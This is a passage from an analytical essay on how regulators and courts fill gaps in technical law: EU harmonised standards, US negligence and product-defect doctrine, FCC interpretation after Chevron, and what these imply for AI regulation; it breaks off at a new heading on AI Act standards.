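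According to Adam Leon Smith, the revision of the main cement standard has taken more than a decade, and the delay has driven producers to look for other ways to comply.

### How private standards became part of EU law

James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin, and laid its floors on crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. Cracks spread through the floors and ceilings until nobody could use the building. The builder spent €1.5 million on repairs and sued Irish Asphalt in June 2008. Ireland's High Court found that the rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell in damp air, and that its sulphur content broke the Irish version of EN 13242. Irish Asphalt appealed, and in December 2014 the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling.

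The Court said EU judges could interpret the standard even though a private body had written it, because a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited "forms part of EU law". The Commission had requested the standard, supervised the work and decided whether to cite it, and the standard determined which products got the presumption of conformity.

The Court also told the Irish judges that they didn't have to presume that rock made to the standard was of good enough quality for the buyer. The presumption serves to let products circulate within the EU and doesn't govern contracts between a buyer and a seller, so it protects a company against regulators but not necessarily against its customers. The Irish courts also didn't have to confine themselves to the standard's test methods or to tests at the time of delivery. They could rely on tests of rock taken from the finished building.

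If standards are part of the law, people have a strong claim to read them for free. But standards organisations sell them and depend on the income. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the standards organisations' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, partly because people may need a standard to check whether a product complies with the law.

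The judgment left copyright untouched, as CEN-CENELEC's *ECJ* (2024) stresses. Gornet and Maxwell add that it is unclear whether the Commission now has to publish every harmonised standard or only release them on request. BusinessEurope (2025), the employers' lobby, blames the courts' growing involvement for delays in drafting and says the 2024 ruling has endangered cooperation with the international standards bodies, which worry about their copyright. BusinessEurope has an interest in the matter, but the concern is plausible because much of CENELEC's catalogue comes from IEC. It also cites a study finding that the EU pays less than €1 of every €100 that goes into the European standards system. If revenue from selling standards falls, the system will need other funding to replace it.

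### The objection to private law-making

Both rulings strengthen an old complaint about the New Approach. If standards are law, private committees are making law, and many of their members work for the companies that will have to obey it. Experts or their employers pay for the experts to take part. Consumer groups and trade unions have some EU funding and a right to comment, but they have far fewer people to send. *Compliance and Enforcement in the AIA through AI* (Micklitz and Sartor, 2024) describes the AI Act as a continuation of this model that pursues "privatising law-making and law enforcement" within a broad public framework.

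The usual reply, which the Court gave in *James Elliott*, is that the committee only prepares a text, and the Commission, which answers to the European Parliament, turns it into law by citing it. Advocate General Medina went further in the Public.Resource.Org case and said that the Commission should count as the institution that adopts the standard. Gornet and Maxwell are only partly convinced. They note that neither Parliament nor the governments have a veto, and that the Commission lacks the staff to examine every standard thoroughly.

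The reply works well for choosing how to measure sulphur, which few voters would want to debate, but less well for deciding how much sulphur to allow, because a lower limit makes buildings more expensive and a higher one means more cracked floors. The value of the Commission's control depends on whether the Commission uses it against committees, as it did in January 2025.

### The cybersecurity of connected devices

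The Radio Equipment Directive of 2014 covers nearly everything that sends or receives radio signals, from phones to baby monitors. Three of its essential requirements deal with cybersecurity. A device must not harm the network, must protect personal data and privacy, and must protect its user from fraud. These requirements had no effect until the Commission said which devices they covered. It did so on 29 October 2021 and gave manufacturers until 1 August 2024 to comply.

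Manufacturers needed a standard to specify, for example, what protecting a user's privacy meant for a smartwatch. The Commission requested one from CEN and CENELEC in August 2022, nine months after adopting the rules, with a deadline of 30 September 2023. The two organisations asked for at least nine more months. Nobody had written harmonised standards on these subjects before. In July 2023, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2444* (2023) postponed the rules by a year, to 1 August 2025, because complying without a standard would be "very cumbersome".

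The Commission consulted the public before the postponement and received 45 replies, 36 of them from industry, according to its explanatory memorandum (2023). Some respondents objected that insecure devices were already on sale and that manufacturers should have to act urgently, while others wanted an even longer delay. Some laboratories said they were ready to test devices without the standard. The Commission correctly answered that manufacturers could comply early, but this gave them little incentive to do so.

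CEN and CENELEC finished the standard, EN 18031, in 2024. Its three parts cover internet-connected devices in general, devices that handle personal data (including toys and childcare equipment), and devices that handle money. The Commission cited all three parts on 30 January 2025 in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025), but it did not accept everything in them.

The EN 18031 standard let manufacturers make passwords optional, but a device that lets users go without one gets no presumption of conformity. For toys and childcare devices, the standard offered several ways to control access, some of which might not work with parental controls. A manufacturer that leaves parents without control also loses the presumption. The part on devices that handle money listed several ways of securing software updates, such as digital signatures. The Commission found none of them sufficient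 alone, so it withheld the presumption for that passage. Under the Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024*, manufacturers of devices covered by that passage must go to a notified body, however well they have designed the product. According to the guidance, 24 notified bodies were competent to do the work.

These restrictions are good evidence that the Commission does more than approve what committees send it. They also show how a vague term becomes something an inspector can check. "Protection of personal data and privacy" became, among many other things, the question of whether the user can skip the password, which anyone with the device can answer. By contrast, when the Commission recently cited two updated standards on chemicals in toys, an older subject, it simply found that they met the law's requirements.

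The Commission cited the standard just under 30 months after requesting it, which left manufacturers six months before the rules applied. In October 2024, before that citation, the EU adopted a broader law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which includes all three requirements. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026) therefore repeals the radio rules from 11 December 2027. They will have applied for about 28 months, slightly less time than it took to produce and cite the standard.

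### What careful behaviour costs

US courts can fill the same kind of gap without a committee. Someone who causes injury through *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care, has to pay for it. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, made the best-known attempt to define reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge full of flour had broken loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sunk. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and nearby tugs could probably have saved the barge if he had been on board. Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept him on board.

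He compared the cost of the precaution, B, with the probability of the accident, P, times the size of the loss, L. The owner was careless if

B < P × L

Suppose a tug owner can buy a radio that receives weather forecasts for $100 a year. Without it, the chance of losing a $50,000 barge in a storm is 1 in 100 each year. With it, the chance is 1 in 200. That reduction of 0.005 is worth 0.005 × $50,000 = $250 a year, so a careful owner buys the radio. A spare radio also costs $100 a year but only lowers the chance from 1 in 200 to 1 in 250. That is worth 0.001 × $50,000 = $50 a year, so the owner can reasonably do without it. P in the formula is best read as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of the loss.

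Hand put no figures into his formula. He held that the barge's attendant should have been aboard during working hours in a busy wartime harbour. Two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus*, he conceded that the test applies numbers to an "incommensurable subject-matter". Judges and juries mostly use the formula to organise their thoughts, which is good enough in barge cases because people in the trade know roughly how often barges sink.

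The formula is much less useful when nobody knows P, the probability of the loss. An AI developer should run a $10 million test that might prevent a $10 billion loss if the test lowers the probability of that loss by more than 1 in 1,000. But if one expert puts the reduction at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000, the formula gives opposite answers, and each side in a lawsuit can hire an expert whose estimate supports its case.

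### Why following the industry is not enough

Companies often defend themselves by saying they did what everyone else does. Hand had already dealt with this defense in 1932, in the *T.J. Hooper* case. Two tugs were towing coal barges north from Virginia in March 1928 when a storm sank two of the barges off New Jersey. A government station had broadcast forecasts of the storm, and captains of other tugs heard them and took shelter. The captains of these two tugs had brought their own radios, which did not work.

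Only one company supplied radios to its tugs at the time, and the rest left the matter to their crews. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". The courts decide what care requires, and some precautions are so important that a company cannot excuse omitting them on the grounds that its competitors do too.

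Without this principle, an industry could lower its legal duties by being careless together. But the ruling also rested on facts that made the case easy, since a suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and other tugs had just shown that it worked. A court would find it much harder to blame an AI developer for lacking a safeguard that nobody had yet built. Once one developer adopts a safeguard and shows that it works at a tolerable price, competitors without it would probably face a greater risk of liability.

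### Defective designs

A person injured by a product can also sue over the product itself, without showing that anyone was careless. In many US states, a product has a *design defect* if the manufacturer could have reduced a foreseeable risk by using a reasonable alternative design, and the product is not reasonably safe without that design. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and lawyers, wrote this version of the test in 1998. Courts in some states also ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

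In the classic example, a Ford Pinto stalled on a California motorway in May 1972, and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto's fuel tank ruptured and the car caught fire, killing the driver and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. At trial, the plaintiffs produced a list of design changes with prices. For $15.30 a car, Ford could have made the tank safe in a rear collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour. The jury found against Ford in February 1978, and an appeals court upheld the judgment in 1981.

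By the time of the verdict, the US government had already required the fuel systems of new cars to withstand a rear impact at 30 miles per hour. Carmakers could check whether they met this requirement by crashing a car and looking for leaks, instead of guessing what a jury would think of a fuel tank. In most states, meeting a federal standard like this helps the manufacturer in court, but the design can still be found defective.

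People suing over chatbots in the US now make design defect claims too. They can fairly easily propose an alternative design if the complaint is that a chatbot lacked an age check. If the fault lies in what the model learned, they have to argue that different training would have prevented the harm without making the model worse in other ways, and they have no list of parts and prices to support that argument.

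### Software under the new Product Liability Directive

The EU has had a law on defective products since 1985, alongside the system of standards. A new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, replaces it for products that go on the market after that date. The old directive left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one expressly includes software, and with it AI systems, but not free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

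Software is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that EU or national law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including how people can be expected to use the software, what other products it connects to, and how any ability to keep learning after release affects it. The software must also meet the relevant cybersecurity requirements. A manufacturer that keeps control of its software through updates remains responsible for defects that arise after the sale, including those caused by its failure to supply a necessary security update. Releasing a better version does not by itself make the earlier one defective.

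The phrase about what a person is entitled to expect comes from the 1985 directive. It is still imprecise after forty years, but courts have given it some content. In a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the Court of Justice held that if a group of devices has an abnormal risk of failure, each device in the group can count as defective, even without proof that the device itself is faulty. The same reasoning could matter for AI, since all copies of a model share its faults.

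The directive also links lawsuits to the safety rules. If an injured person shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if one is at least likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. It can also usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although countries may limit this defence. Developers have good reason to try this defence because they often learn what their models can do only after release.

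Claimants can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. They cannot recover for discrimination alone, so a woman rejected for a job by a faulty screening tool would have to rely on other laws.

### What AI lacks

The gravel standard took almost twice as long as EN 18031, the standard for connected devices, but the delay hardly mattered because gravel does not change. By the time EN 18031 arrived, the EU had already adopted the law that would replace the rules it supported. A procedure that takes two and a half years even in the faster case suits products that stay much the same for a decade, but developers now release new AI models every few months. Requirements to keep logs or to protect a model's files from theft should go out of date more slowly.

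Product safety law also developed with a record of injuries to draw on. Cracked floors and burning cars are visible, and over the years engineers learn from them which limits are too loose. Courts can use the same record to get some idea of P and L, the probability and severity of harm. But a rejected job applicant rarely learns that software treated her unfairly, and there are no past cases from which to estimate the risk of the worst harms that people fear from advanced AI.

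The lack of agreed tests may be the most serious difficulty. Pouget and colleagues compare AI with food safety, where experts can call a food acceptable if a sample contains less than a certain amount of lead. They doubt that experts on high-risk AI could set similar limits, because the systems are too varied and nobody has long experience with them. Gornet and Maxwell add that an AI system's test performance depends heavily on the situation and on its training data.

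Experts sometimes disagree on what to measure. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied, also correctly, that defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program generally cannot be fair in both senses, so a committee writing a fairness test has to choose between them.

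Gornet and Maxwell conclude that a standard may specify how to measure fairness but should never set how much unfairness is acceptable, which they would leave to regulators and judges. They are right that engineers have no special authority to decide this, but regulators can still set a number. In 1978 US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring tests. They generally treat it as evidence of discrimination if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. A limit on lead in food is also a decision about how much harm to tolerate. People accept it more readily because it is based on decades of evidence and backed by a public authority.

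The shortage of experience matters more because the AI Act ties providers' obligations to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which Micklitz and Sartor identify as the least demanding of three levels that lawyers use for technical safety. The more demanding levels refer to the latest science, whether or not companies have adopted it. Old trades such as building have good, generally acknowledged methods, but a committee working on AI may find that no acknowledged method exists for the problem at hand. It then has to invent one or write down what companies happen to do.

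One option is to write standards for a company's procedures, such as how it assesses risks and who signs off on a release, which inspectors can check. But relying on these standards can be risky, as a case from product safety law shows. The French company PIP sold breast implants with a CE mark for years while filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone. A notified body had inspected and approved its quality system, but the paperwork described a different gel and the inspectors did not test the implants.

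## What happened when US telecom law left its key terms to the regulator?

Congress left most of the gaps in US telecommunications law to a single regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The law has no equivalent of Europe's committees of engineers. The president appoints the FCC's five commissioners with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. In practice the president's party gets the majority, so control of the FCC usually changes when the presidency changes parties.

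The FCC and the courts took ten years to settle how much of their networks phone companies had to share with rivals. They took about 29 years to decide what kind of service broadband is, and about as long to decide what an autodialer is. But when somebody used AI to fake the president's voice in January 2024, the FCC ruled on it 18 days later.

### Is broadband more like a phone line or a website?

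The Telecommunications Act of 1996 distinguishes two kinds of service. A *telecommunications service* carries information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, without changing it. An *information service* offers "a capability" for acquiring, storing, retrieving or processing information via telecommunications. A phone line belongs in the first category and a website in the second. Broadband could fit either definition, because the provider carries data to and from Netflix but also gives customers the ability to retrieve what Netflix has stored.

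The category matters because a company that sells a telecommunications service is a *common carrier*, like a railway. It has to serve customers without discrimination and at just and reasonable prices. Companies that sell information services do not have these duties. The dispute has mostly been about *net neutrality*, the principle that internet providers should not block, slow down or favour particular websites.

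In 2002 the FCC decided that internet access over cable was purely an information service. Brand X, a small Californian internet provider that wanted the right to use the cable companies' lines, challenged the decision and won on appeal. In 2005 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 6–3 in *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X*. Much depended on the meaning of "offering". The majority thought that a cable company offers internet access as a finished product, much as a car dealer offers cars and not engines. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that a pizzeria that brings pizzas to customers' homes offers delivery as well as pizza.

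The majority found the FCC's reading reasonable, which was enough under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. It did not have to decide which of these readings was better.

### How *Chevron* worked

The doctrine takes its name from a 1984 case about air pollution. Companies needed a permit to modify a "stationary source" of pollution, and the Clean Air Act did not make clear whether that meant a whole plant or each polluting machine in it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose the whole plant, so a company could avoid the permit by cutting emissions from one machine when it raised them from another. The Supreme Court accepted this reading and set out a two-step test. A judge first asks whether Congress has directly answered the question and, if it has, applies that answer. If the statute is silent or ambiguous, the judge must accept any reasonable reading by the agency that administers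 it, even if the judge would read it differently.

*What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (Bullock, 2024) gives an example. Congress let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and the department applied them to motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers objected that anything above one horsepower was not small. The court found the word ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won. Without *Chevron*, the judges would have had to decide for themselves whether a three-horsepower motor is small.

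The Supreme Court justified the doctrine by presuming that Congress wants the agency that administers a law to fill its gaps. Agencies know the subject, and they answer to a president voters can remove. But if several readings are reasonable, an agency can switch between them. The EPA had changed its own reading of "source" before the 1984 case, and the Court did not treat the change as a reason to deny deference.

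### The same statute, read four ways in 22 years

The FCC soon wanted to regulate the companies it had placed outside its own authority. In 2008 it ordered Comcast, a cable company, to stop interfering with customers' file sharing. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., threw out the order in *Comcast v. FCC* (2010) because the FCC had not shown that any statute gave it this power. The FCC then issued general rules, but in *Verizon v. FCC* (2014) the same court struck down the bans on blocking and discrimination because they treated internet providers as common carriers, even though the FCC still classified them as something else.

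To keep its rules, the FCC therefore had to change the classification. In 2015, under President Obama, it declared broadband a telecommunications service. The Washington court upheld this in 2016 as a reasonable reading. In December 2017, under President Trump, the FCC returned broadband to "information service" and repealed most of the rules. The same court upheld that too, in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019). In April 2024, under President Biden, the FCC voted to classify broadband as a telecommunications service again.

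Congress had not changed the definitions in that time. Under *Chevron*, the judges could approve opposite answers without contradicting themselves because they asked only whether each of the FCC's answers was permissible.

### The end of *Chevron*

On 28 June 2024, two months after the FCC's vote, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Fishing companies had objected to a federal rule that made them pay for the government observers on their boats. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". He argued that ambiguity is often an accident of drafting, so it does not show that Congress wanted the agency to decide. In his view, even an unclear statute has one best meaning, which judges must find with their ordinary tools,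 and any other reading "is not permissible".

Roberts also complained that *Chevron* let agencies change position as often as they liked. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with him, gave broadband as the example. Each administration had called its own reading of the law reasonable, and broadband companies could never be sure of their duties.

Justice Elena Kagan dissented, joined by two colleagues. She drew her examples from cases that agencies had faced, including when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" and how many sightseeing flights are compatible with restoring the "natural quiet" of the Grand Canyon. A dictionary doesn't help much with either question. She thought Congress would rather have chemists at the Food and Drug Administration decide the first, and officials who answer to the president weigh tourism against quiet in the second.

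Agencies kept more power than some of the headlines suggested. Bamberger, Boccuzzi and colleagues, in *After Chevron*, point out that the doctrine only ever decided cases in which a judge disagreed with the agency but found its reading reasonable. Several other forms of deference remain:

- **Express delegation.** Congress can tell an agency to define a term, or to regulate where it finds this "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then checks that the agency stayed within the limits of that power and gave sensible reasons, and otherwise leaves its choice alone.
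- **Fact-finding.** In formal proceedings, an agency's findings of fact stand if substantial evidence supports them. Judges decide what "competition" means in a statute, but they will rarely recount the competitors.
- **Respect for expertise.** Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), a judge gives an agency's reading as much weight as its care, reasoning and consistency deserve. The agency has to persuade the judge, and a reading that it adopted soon after the law passed and has kept ever since is the most persuasive.

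Earlier rulings that upheld particular agency decisions under *Chevron* also remain in force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), agencies may lose more often in the lower courts, but judges could soften the effect by giving more weight to *Skidmore* or finding delegations more readily.

A year later, the Supreme Court upheld an express delegation in another telecom case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Opponents of the fund that subsidises phone and internet service in poor and rural areas argued that Congress had given the FCC too much freedom to decide how much companies must pay into it. The Court rejected that argument by six votes to three.

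### Major questions

The Supreme Court applied a separate doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), holding that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a *major question*, one of vast economic and political significance. The EPA had read an old provision of the Clean Air Act as letting it push electricity generation away from coal. The Court thought Congress would not have settled something so important in vague words.

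The doctrine existed before *Loper Bright* as an exception to *Chevron*. It restricts agencies more than the new ruling does, because an agency with the better reading of an unclear statute can win under *Loper Bright* but may still lose if the question is major. Nobody has a precise test for what makes a question major. Kagan conceded that judges disagree about the doctrine's scope, though she thought it affected only a tiny share of agency decisions.

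### The Sixth Circuit settles the classification

Broadband companies challenged the 2024 order in several courts, and the cases were combined in the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In August 2024 the court suspended the order because net neutrality was probably a major question and the 1996 Act probably did not give the FCC clear authority over it. On 2 January 2025, in *In re MCP No. 185*, the court annulled the order, holding that broadband is an information service on the best reading of the statute. It therefore did not need the major questions doctrine.

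The judges relied mainly on the words "offering of a capability". On their reading, a broadband provider offers an information service if it gives customers the ability to retrieve information, which is what people pay it for, even if it doesn't store or process anything. The FCC objected that a phone company would then provide an information service too, since callers get information from the person at the other end. The judges answered that a caller creates the information by speaking and the phone company only transmits it, whereas a broadband customer retrieves data that already exist on a computer.

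History also counted against the FCC. Its 1980 rules had distinguished basic transmission from "enhanced" services, and Congress built on that distinction in 1996. The FCC then called internet access an information service for all but three of the next 28 years, as Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton noted when the court suspended the order. After *Loper Bright*, a regulator that repeatedly changes its interpretation of a statute has little claim to judicial respect for its latest one.

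The Supreme Court had said that rulings based on *Chevron*, such as *Brand X*, would stand. The Sixth Circuit read this as protecting only the decision that *Brand X* upheld in 2005, the FCC's 2002 ruling on cable, so *Brand X* did not bind the court. By that reasoning, a court ruling that upholds an agency's interpretation gives much less protection to the agency's later decisions, even when they interpret the same words.

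The judges wrote that they could now "end the FCC's vacillations", and they probably have, since the advocacy groups that had defended the order decided in August 2025 not to appeal to the Supreme Court. But careful judges can still disagree about a statute's best meaning. Scalia, who was generally skeptical of regulation, thought in 2005 that cable companies plainly did offer telecommunications along with their other services. Another appeals court may read an equally unclear statute differently from the Sixth Circuit, and Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* predicts more such splits, which last until the Supreme Court takes a case or Congress amends the law.

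### What a phone company's rivals need

In another dispute under the 1996 Act, the FCC kept losing in court even though *Chevron* applied throughout. Deference therefore does not explain the trouble in that dispute, as it seems to in the broadband one.

Congress wanted competition in local phone service, where most areas had a single company. New companies could not afford to dig up every street, so the Act made the established ones rent out parts of their networks. To decide which parts, the FCC had to consider whether access to proprietary parts was "necessary" and whether lack of access to other parts would "impair" a rival's ability to offer its service.

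The Act gave the FCC six months to write the first rules, and the agency met the deadline in August 1996. It took a generous view of what rivals needed, treating almost any extra cost or loss of quality as an impairment. In *AT&T v. Iowa Utilities Board* (1999), the Supreme Court called the Act "a model of ambiguity" but still found this reading unreasonable, because it put hardly any limit on what rivals could demand. Justice David Souter objected that people call a ladder necessary for changing a light bulb even if they could stand on a chair. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, answered that the rivals were more like someone who already had a ladder and wanted another that was half an inch taller.

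The FCC tried again that autumn. It now considered a rival impaired only if lack of access "materially" reduced its ability to compete. The established companies challenged this through their trade group, USTA, and won in the appeals court in Washington in May 2002. The judges criticised the FCC for applying nearly the same list across the whole country, whatever the local competition, and for treating costs that any new business faces as evidence of impairment.

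In 2003 the FCC therefore left much of the local analysis to state regulators, who knew their own markets. USTA sued again. In March 2004 the court held that Congress had given the decision to the FCC, which could not pass it on to the states.

The rules that finally survived, adopted in December 2004, replaced much of the argument with numerical thresholds. An established company, for example, no longer had to rent one common type of high-capacity line to rivals where the local exchange served at least 60,000 business lines and at least four competitors had installed equipment there with their own fibre connections. These thresholds are crude, but anyone with the data can apply them, as with the limits on sulphur in gravel. The court upheld the rules in *Covad v. FCC* in June 2006, more than ten years after the Act.

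The final rules came too late for the competitors whose needs Congress had told the FCC to consider. AT&T, then mainly a long-distance company, had stopped seeking new household customers in 2004, soon after the second USTA ruling. It later sold itself to SBC, and MCI, another of the largest renters, sold itself to Verizon. Both buyers were established local companies.

*Chevron* deference didn't prevent any of this, because it protected only reasonable readings, and judges can disagree with an agency about what is reasonable. The money at stake also gave the losing side a strong reason to sue after each new version. The FCC might have saved several years by starting in 1996 with a cruder but better-supported numerical test, though it had little data then about where competitors could build for themselves.

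### What is an autodialer?

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts automated calls to people who have not agreed to them. Anyone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly, so a campaign of a million calls can ruin a company.

One of the restrictions covers calls to mobile phones from an "automatic telephone dialing system". Congress defined this as equipment with the capacity to store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator", and to dial them. This definition fit the machines of 1991, which dialed numbers in order and sometimes tied up every line in a hospital. Telemarketers later moved to software that dials from lists of customers. The FCC extended the definition to such systems in 2003, and in 2015 to equipment that could become an autodialer with added software. In 2018 the appeals court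 in Washington struck down the 2015 reading because it would have made every smartphone an autodialer.

The Supreme Court settled the question in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). Noah Duguid kept getting texts warning that someone had tried to log in to his Facebook account, although he had never had one. Facebook's system had stored his number and texted it automatically. All nine justices agreed that this did not meet the statute's definition, because the equipment has to use a random or sequential number generator and Facebook's did not. The Court relied mainly on the sentence's grammar and did not defer to the FCC. Congress would have to change the definition if it no longer matched the technology.

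The definition was precise but became outdated, and most mass callers could avoid the restriction by calling from a list. The FCC tried to interpret the definition more broadly, which led to 18 years of lawsuits for companies and consumers before the Supreme Court rejected the broader interpretation.

### Why the ruling on AI voices took only 18 days

The same Act also restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" but does not define "artificial". On 21 January 2024, two days before the New Hampshire presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. On 8 February the FCC published *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), which confirmed that AI-generated voices are "artificial".

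The ruling took effect immediately, and the FCC (2024) stressed in its news release that it gave state attorneys general a new tool against voice-cloning scams. A company may still use an AI voice if the person called has agreed, so the ruling is not the ban that the release's headline suggests. For telemarketing, the company needs that agreement in writing. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) adds that callers cannot avoid the restriction by having a live employee operate the voice.

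Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the FCC opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023. JD Supra notes that the agency suggested then that the existing restrictions applied. So by January it already had a tentative answer and public comments. Its chairwoman announced the proposal about a week before the ruling came out, according to Cooley's *FCC* (2024).

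The FCC also saved time by issuing a *declaratory ruling*, which states how existing law applies, so it did not have to draft a new rule and take it through the usual rounds of consultation. It could do this because the question was easy. A synthetic voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word, and the commissioners of both parties agreed. Few legitimate businesses wanted to defend unsolicited calls in a cloned voice. In the disputes over broadband and network access, by contrast, large companies stood to lose billions of dollars whichever way the FCC decided.

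The ruling did less to punish the calls that prompted it. The FCC fined the political consultant behind them $6 million in September 2024, but under a different law, which forbids callers from disguising their number to deceive people.

### Do trial courts have to follow the FCC?

For years, companies could treat such rulings as nearly final. Under the Hobbs Act, anyone seeking to overturn an FCC order must petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. Seven appeals courts had concluded from this rule that trial judges must accept the FCC's interpretations of the robocall law in later lawsuits, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2025).

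A case about junk faxes changed this. McLaughlin, a chiropractic practice, had joined a class action against the healthcare company McKesson over unsolicited advertisements by fax. During the case, the FCC decided that the law did not cover faxes received through an online service. The trial judge considered himself bound by that decision, and the class action collapsed. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the judge should have interpreted the law himself while giving "appropriate respect" to the FCC's view, according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*. The majority thought it unfair to hold people to an order that they had no reason to challenge within the 60 days allowed, and that might predate their business. Kagan, dissenting, argued that Congress had given only appeals courts the power to decide whether FCC orders are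 valid, and that a trial judge who ignores an order is in effect deciding its validity.

Companies now get less protection from following the regulator. A business that relied on the FCC's statement that online faxes were exempt can still lose in court and owe $500 per fax. A defendant can also ask any trial judge to reject the FCC's ruling on AI voices. Few judges are likely to do so, because the statute's word "artificial" naturally covers AI voices, but a less obvious ruling on AI would leave companies unsure whether it would hold until an appeals court decided.

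### What this means for AI

Kagan raised AI when the Court heard *Loper Bright* in January 2024, and again in her dissent, where she asked what rules would constrain its development and predicted that courts would play "a commanding role". Bullock agrees that the ruling could do more harm in AI than in most fields. Agencies would often have to regulate AI under old laws, such as the 1938 ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and old laws are bound to have gaps when applied to new technology. An agency can hire engineers and revise its reading when a new kind of model appears, while a judge has to wait for a lawsuit and then learns the subject from the two sides' experts.

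Roberts answered that judges have always handled technical statutes with help from the parties and the agency. In *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy analyst Dean Ball accepts Roberts's legal argument but is less confident about the judges. He notes that the Supreme Court had repeatedly avoided hard questions about the internet, and that Kagan had said the justices were not "the 9 greatest experts" on it. He also fears that agencies will turn to informal guidance and private emails to companies, which courts can hardly review.

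The best argument for independent judgment by courts is stability, because a court's reading of a statute is much harder to reverse than an agency's. An AI developer that spends two years building safeguards to meet a federal rule needs some confidence that the rule will outlast the next election, which broadband companies did not have under *Chevron*.

This argument works for ambiguous terms, such as the two categories of service, where a court can pick one meaning. It is weaker for the words that AI safety laws mostly use. The Supreme Court named "appropriate" and "reasonable" as words Congress can use to leave an agency room to choose. If Congress told an agency to require "reasonable" safeguards for powerful models, the reversals would continue, because one administration could demand outside testing and the next could drop the requirement, as long as each gave adequate reasons. If Congress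 instead required developers to take reasonable care and gave no agency the power to define it, judges would have to decide case by case what reasonable care means.

Congress can also delegate more explicitly. Bullock suggests that it could authorise the Department of Commerce to define "frontier model". A judge would then ask only whether the definition fell within the department's discretion. But the Sixth Circuit's treatment of mobile broadband shows that this discretion has limits. The relevant 1993 provision covers services connected to "the public switched network", a term Congress expressly left for the FCC to define. The FCC later updated its definition to include internet addresses as well as phone numbers. The judges rejected the update because the phrase meant the telephone network in 1993, and the power to define a term did not include the power to change its original meaning.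 A department that defined "frontier model" by computing power in 2027 might want to use measured capabilities in 2030. To be safe, Congress should say that the department may change the criteria as the technology develops.

An agency that tried to regulate the most powerful models under an older, general law would have a harder time than the FCC did with AI voices. A licence requirement for training them would affect some of the largest companies in the world, which would surely argue that it raised a major question. The FCC avoided that difficulty because its ruling applied a familiar restriction to a new way of doing the same thing.

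These doctrines cover only federal agencies and statutes. State courts decide under their own law how much weight to give a state regulator, so *Loper Bright* does not govern how they read the AI laws of California or New York. States can also act where a federal agency has lost its power. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to let the FCC forbid all state net neutrality rules, and California has had its own since 2018. Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* reports that the state laws stayed in effect after the Sixth Circuit's ruling. A provider therefore still may not slow down a website for customers in California, though it now may in Ohio.

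## Why are the technical standards for the EU AI Act late?

For high-risk AI systems, the EU used the same method as for gravel and connected devices. The law sets the aims, and CEN and CENELEC write the standards. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants and AI that performs a safety function in a medical device. Providers must reduce risk until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". They must also design the systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness (roughly, the ability to cope with errors and unexpected inputs) and to let people oversee them "effectively".

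Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them a week before that date, when only one standard was finished.

### What a standard on human oversight would have to settle

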